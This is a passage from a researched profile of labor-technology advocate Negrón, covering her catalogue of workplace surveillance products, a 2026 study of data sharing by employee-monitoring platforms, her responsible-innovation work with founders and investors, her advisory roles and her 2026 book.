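Andreessen and Horowitz consider bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. A new company has less money, fewer customers and a weaker brand than its established rivals, which can also lobby for rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Economists call this regulatory capture. Andreessen and Horowitz argue that it reduces competition, which slows productivity growth and eventually causes living standards to stagnate. As evidence, they note that productivity is growing more slowly than it did before the 1970s. This is weak evidence because many other things have changed since then, and they do not isolate the effect of regulation.

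Their concern about costs is still reasonable. An impact assessment that Oracle's lawyers could finish in a week might occupy a ten-person company for much of a month. Lawmakers often exempt small companies for this reason, and Negrón objects to these exemptions. She replies that small companies adapt quickly to new rules while giant ones find ways around them, but she gives no source.

A law can avoid part of the conflict by covering companies based on what they do instead of how much they earn. The 2019 bill did this for data brokers. The firm later took a broadly similar position. *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, by two of a16z's policy staff, argues that AI rules should regulate harmful use and leave the development of models alone. Most of Negrón's complaints are about use. A ban on predicting which workers will join a union, for example, would still let developers build any model they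 liked.

The firm has a financial interest in the dispute. Negrón's 2021 report lists Andreessen Horowitz among the investors that backed "problematic" products in her database with limited checks, but does not name the products.

### From a catalog to measurements

Negrón's catalog shows which tools vendors offer and what they promise, but not how common the tools are. A product with two customers gets one entry, the same as a camera system in 2,500 restaurants. Negrón stopped collecting when she had enough evidence that Little Tech was pervasive, so her percentages describe her list and not the market. It is also unclear what her total of 550 includes, because in her methods section the 550 are all products, while in her summary and the article with Nguyen they are products, companies and investors.

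Harm is even harder to establish this way. Vendors have an incentive to exaggerate, and software marketed as detecting contempt in a job applicant's face may not detect it at all, though someone could still lose a job because of its errors. Privacy policies are also weak evidence, since a company may collect less than its policy allows or share more than it admits.

*Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the last possibility on nine widely used monitoring platforms. (This Nguyen is Stephanie Nguyen of Columbia Law School, not Negrón's co-author.) The researchers, from Northeastern and three other universities, signed up as an employer, created accounts for a boss and an employee, and used software that intercepts internet traffic to record what each platform sent to outside companies. Negrón was not involved, but two of the nine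 platforms, Hubstaff and When I Work, appear in her 2021 report.

All nine platforms sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to third parties. The study's website, also titled *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), reports 121 instances of this, with recipients including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Of these, 76 involved a manager's account and 45 an ordinary worker's. The platforms also sent information about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains. Individual platforms contacted between 14 and 54 domains each. Three platforms could track a worker's location at any time, even with the app in the background.

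Only two of the nine companies publicly named any of the third parties, and both lists were incomplete. Finding these gaps is the study's clearest advance on Negrón's method, which had to depend on public disclosures. In Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers’ information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026), Laura Edelson, who reviewed the study, said there had been "very little hard measurement of where worker data actually goes".

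The study's nine platforms were not a random sample, and the researchers observed test accounts, not people at work. Northeastern University's press release overstates the result by referring to "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies". The team counted 145 domains, several of which can belong to one company, and some, such as Stripe's, provide ordinary services like payments. Deputy, one of the nine platforms, replied that it used trusted vendors and that most of what it shared did not identify anyone. The study cannot show what the recipients did with the data, or whether any worker lost pay or a job because of it.

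Negrón was more measured when she spoke to Bussewitz for the story that also covered this study. She said many employers use monitoring tools openly and let employee boards review them, a point largely missing from her 2021 report. But she added that workers with the least power tend to be "testing grounds" for the most intrusive tools.

The researchers' main proposal is to ban the sale or sharing of workers' data outright. The ban would apply to vendors of any size, removing the problem that Negrón tried to illustrate with Argyle. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *‘Bossware’ Is Spying on Workers and Sharing Their Data*, a summary by members of the team, rejects the usual alternative of telling people about data collection and asking for their consent. Consent means little to a worker who must install an app to clock in. Several states, including New York and Connecticut, require employers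 to notify workers of monitoring. California has gone further. In *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, Lansing (2026) reported in October that the state had recently passed four laws setting initial limits on automation at work.

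## Work with founders, investors and workers

Negrón's research on Little Tech dealt mostly with products that employers could already buy. In parallel, she tried to reach the people who decide what those products will be, first start-up founders and investors and later workers.

### Responsible innovation and worker voice

Responsible innovation is the practice of weighing a product's social harms and benefits while its founders are still building the company. The makers of a scheduling app, for example, might ask before launch whether managers could use it to punish people who turn down late shifts, and then drop the feature that makes this easy. Such steps are voluntary, whereas regulation also binds unwilling companies, because an agency or a court can penalize them.

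Worker voice refers to the ways workers influence decisions about their work, including which technology their employer uses and how. It differs from responsible innovation, which a founder can practice without speaking to workers. TechEquity's *Take the mic worker voice* (2025) argues that developers and employers mostly leave workers out, and cites the UC Berkeley Labor Center's list of resulting harms, which includes lower wages, deskilling and more intense work.

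Some forms of worker voice are much stronger than others. Partnership on AI's *AI is Reshaping our Jobs, but Who is Determining the Future* describes a two-year project, supported by the Ford Foundation, to bring employees' views into companies' decisions about AI. The sessions brought out deep concern about job security and some excitement about handing off menial tasks, but the companies remained free to ignore both. A union, by contrast, can usually enforce a contract. Partnership on AI's *Seeking Worker Input in the Use of AI* draws on interviews with three unions that had secured job safeguards related to AI. The safeguards cover about 30,000 people in the United States, Italy and Ireland.

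### The Startups & Society Initiative

Negrón's main project on responsible innovation began with Lyel Resner, a co-founder of the technology company Swayable. In 2018 Resner found few tools and no community for people who wanted to build technology companies responsibly, even around Y Combinator, a well-known start-up program. Resner teamed up with Negrón, then a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation, and they launched the Startups & Society Initiative in 2020. They recount this in *Why Impact Investing Needs to Prioritize Public Interest Technology*, a 2023 essay for the foundation.

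The initiative was a nonprofit think tank, and its best-known product was a free guide for founders, *Getting Started with Responsible Innovation*. Negrón wrote it with Resner, Omosefe Aivebbomwan, Claire Veuthey and Frances Armas-Edwards, drawing on more than 100 interviews with founders, investors and others. The guide argues, mainly on commercial grounds, that companies whose business models and cultures fit the good of society will last longer and return more to shareholders. It also warns that people routinely abuse technology in ways its creators never foresaw. These abuses resemble the "off-label" uses in Negrón's Little Tech report, but the guide is written for founders, who could still change the design.

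Kareem Amin of Clay, whose product automates data gathering for salespeople and recruiters, was one of the founders who endorsed the guide. He said on the Startups and Society Initiative's website that the guide's advice offered "a structured way to think" about keeping the technology's uses positive. Negrón's definition of Little Tech includes data for recruiters, so the guide reached at least one company of the kind she was cataloging. Amin's testimonial doesn't establish whether Clay changed anything, though. The initiative also reported that leaders at Stanford, IBM and Disney had used the guide, but didn't say what they did differently afterwards.

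The initiative held its founders' summit with Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies and investors. In June 2022, the consortium announced that its advisory board had ratified a charter (Responsible Innovation Labs, 2022). Its backers include venture capital firms such as General Catalyst, Khosla Ventures and Bessemer, as well as endowment managers at Oxford and Princeton, according to its program statement on Impala, a site with data on nonprofits.

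Accounts of the summit's size differ. Resner and Negrón wrote in 2023 that it had attracted more than 700 leaders "each year since 2020". InfluenceWatch, which profiles advocacy groups from a conservative viewpoint, dates the consortium's first public event to November 2022 and puts attendance at nearly 500, including people online. The initiative's later statement gives only a figure of 700 or more, which may be a total for several events.

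In 2025 the Startups and Society Initiative merged into Responsible Innovation Labs. In a closing statement, the initiative called responsible innovation "now the zeitgeist" and said that people were even attacking it, "which is a sign of its resonance." An attack shows that somebody noticed the idea, but getting companies to act on it is much harder. The initiative also pitched the idea differently from the way a labor advocate might, promising founders that speed combined with intention gives them an advantage over speed alone.

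In SOCAP Global's *A better way to build*, the consortium's staff recommend that start-ups forecast the risks and benefits of an AI system, audit and document its outputs for bias, have people try to make it fail, and collect feedback after release. These are sensible ways to find unintended harms.

### The case to investors

In *Public Interest Tech Has a Pipeline Problem*, part of a sponsored series in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Resner and Negrón (2022) argued to investors and foundations that the people who fund founders can ask for different things. They noted that quarterly venture funding had never reached $100 billion before 2021, then passed that mark in every quarter that year. They thought a culture of "growth above all" had survived years of calls for ethical technology, and cited Coworker's study of Little Tech as evidence.

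They made five recommendations, which Giving Compass, a site for donors, summarized:

- Build the capacity to invest early in companies with a social purpose, particularly those whose founders are women or people of color.
- Demand more of traditional venture funds as limited partners.
- Create a community of investors, advocates and technologists.
- Support new fund managers who are women or people of color.
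- Learn from accelerators, the programs that train and fund new start-ups.

The second probably has the most force. Limited partners are the endowments, pension funds and foundations whose money venture firms invest. A founder can turn down advice from a think tank, but a venture firm that wants to raise another fund has to listen to its limited partners. The first and fourth would change who gets money, which is worthwhile in itself but doesn't guarantee a different product, because a founder from any background may still need to sell what employers want to buy.

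The 2023 essay offered reasons why impact investors, who seek social benefits as well as a return, had done so little of this. Impact investing had grown to an estimated $1.164 trillion, but most of it went to fields with accepted ways to measure results, such as climate, health and financial services. The results of preventing harm are harder to measure. A fund can report how many solar panels it paid for, but it would struggle to count the union drives that employers did not spy on.

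Resner and Negrón wanted impact investors to back ordinary companies too, pool their money with foundations, and hire people who had run purpose-driven businesses. They also urged impact investors to move faster to keep up with other investors, without weakening their checks. Doing both is difficult because careful checking takes time, and Negrón's 2021 report blamed investors for backing "problematic" products after limited checks.

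As evidence of demand, the essay cites a survey by the venture firm 500 Global in which 91 percent of founders said that responsible company building would make an investor more attractive. But founders can say this in a survey without giving anything up, and one with two months of cash left will probably take money from whoever offers it.

According to her Social Science Research Council profile, Negrón was also a consultant with Transform Finance, a nongovernmental organization that works on the links between finance and social justice, and co-founded the Racial Equity Community Innovators Lab, an incubator for nonprofits and social enterprises that build political and economic power in Black and brown communities.

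### Advisory roles

Negrón's publisher says she advises the Partnership on AI, Axon's ethics council and Responsible Innovation Labs. Partnership on AI's *Industry, Academic, and Civil Society Leaders Join PAI’s Global Task Force* (2023) names her among the 15 initial members of its task force on inclusive AI. The other members included researchers from Google, IBM, Apple and Intel. Coworker was the only labor organizing group represented.

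Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, first named her to a community coalition. Its *EEAC Kickoff 2024* lists her on the American half of its Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. The council reviews a limited number of early-stage products each year, according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Responsible innovation requires early review, but the council can't examine products that Axon doesn't bring to it.

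Axon's earlier AI ethics board voted 8–4 in 2022 against even a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, Axon announced a much larger plan to station such drones in schools and public places and link them to live surveillance cameras. Nine members resigned, writing in Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They also credited the board with successes, including Axon's decision to keep facial recognition out of its products. Negrón was not one of the nine, but her council has the same basic weakness, since it can only advise.

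The main evidence for Negrón's tie to Responsible Innovation Labs is the publisher's statement. The consortium's program statement names three advisers as examples, but not Negrón. Some role is plausible because the consortium absorbed the initiative she co-founded.

### The limits of voluntary guidance

This kind of guidance works best with founders who already want it. The companies that worried Negrón most in her Little Tech research were often selling surveillance on purpose, funded by investors who expected it to sell. A bias audit might improve software that scores job applicants, but it wouldn't help with a "union vulnerability index", which harms workers when it works as intended.

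The commercial argument in the founders' guide is also weaker for workplace technology than for most consumer products. People who dislike an app can delete it, and the company loses revenue. A warehouse worker who dislikes a monitoring app usually can't delete it, because the employer is the customer. If one vendor refuses to sell live location tracking, the employer can buy it from a competitor, and the vendor that refused may just lose business.

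This is why labor groups tend to put law and bargaining first. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* calls on Congress to make it easier for workers to organize and to clarify their right to bargain about AI, so they can shape the tools managers use.

In a 2023 essay, Resner and Negrón reply that early investors can steer a company before its practices are established. Their examples are ChatGPT, Airbnb and Zoom, which are not social enterprises but affect education, housing and health care. Resner and Negrón write that "the landscape would be markedly different" if the companies and their first investors had paid more attention to social issues. This is conjecture, because they give no example of an investor who changed a product in this way.

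Working with investors is reasonable as far as influence goes, since anyone who blames them for the spread of surveillance already accepts that they shape products. Early choices are also easier to change. If a company never collects workers' home addresses, it won't have to delete them later, and no customers will depend on them.

Some investors have a financial reason to care, too. In a 2023 statement cited by the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), investors managing or advising on $4.5 trillion warned that neglecting workers' basic needs risks high turnover, unrest and lawsuits. But those costs fall mainly on employers, so an investor in a small monitoring vendor can do well while the vendor's customers lose staff.

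The harder problem is that the reply works only if most investors cooperate, since a founder turned away by one fund can go to another. A rule that covers every vendor avoids this problem if somebody enforces it. The objection is therefore strong against replacing law with voluntary guidance. Negrón has not proposed that, and her work at Coworker also includes calls for new laws and standard impact assessments. Founders who had already tried such assessments could show lawmakers which ones work.

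### The Future of Workers Initiative

Negrón gave workers a larger part in her next organization, the Future of Workers Initiative. She founded the nonprofit, with early funding from Ford, to help workers, businesses and investors shape workplace technology together. According to its launch release, *New Initiative Unites Workers and Industry to Forge the Future of AI*, it planned to build local and national networks of workers, test new forms of dialogue between workers and industry, and develop guidelines for particular industries. It also offers workers financial support.

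The plan was to add the resulting standards to procedures that companies and investors already use. For example, if a network of home care aides decided that no app should track them after a shift, a venture firm could add this to the questions it asks before investing, and a corporate board could add it to its review of risks to staff. Workers would write these standards themselves, whereas founders' guides leave founders to imagine what workers might object to.

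Negrón said in the release that workers who have "the time and space to understand technology trends" develop their own solutions and policy proposals. This fits what she had learned in the food pantry. Time is also a practical concern, because hourly workers lose pay when they attend a meeting. The release describes intentions and names no investor that had adopted a standard, and the initiative can't make investors agree with the workers it brings to meet them.

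### *The Human Interface*

Negrón addressed workers directly in her book *The Human Interface*, published by Greenleaf Book Group with a hardcover date of May 19, 2026. According to the publisher, she argues that workplace technology is not "off-limits" to the people who work under it, and that they can understand it, question it and help decide what comes next. The publisher says the book covers how AI, tracking apps and scheduling tools affect pay, time and privacy, and includes examples of workers who have pushed back and questions to ask when a new system changes a job.

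Negrón's earlier research suggests that workers most need to ask what a tool collects, whether managers use it for anything beyond its stated purpose, who else receives the data, and whether a person checks its decisions. They may struggle to get answers, since Negrón herself could not find out what some vendors collected, and a supervisor may know even less.

The publisher also promises easy ways for people without a union to raise concerns and protect themselves. Most American workers have no union. Federal labor law protects most private-sector employees who raise concerns about working conditions together, whether or not they are in a union, so it is usually safer for five coworkers to ask a question together than for one to ask it alone. But the employer can still keep the software after hearing their concerns. According to the book's subtitle, workers can step into the conversation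 about technology "and Lead It", but to lead it they would normally need a contract or a law that lets them refuse.

### Her position in late 2026

Negrón was still at Coworker in August 2026, when the Associated Press interviewed her about monitoring apps. Her Federation of American Scientists profile doesn't list a post at the federation. It doesn't mention Coworker either, but that isn't evidence that she has left. Her publisher's biography may be out of date, because it describes her as still convening founders and investors at the Startups & Society Initiative, which had merged into Responsible Innovation Labs the year before the book came out.
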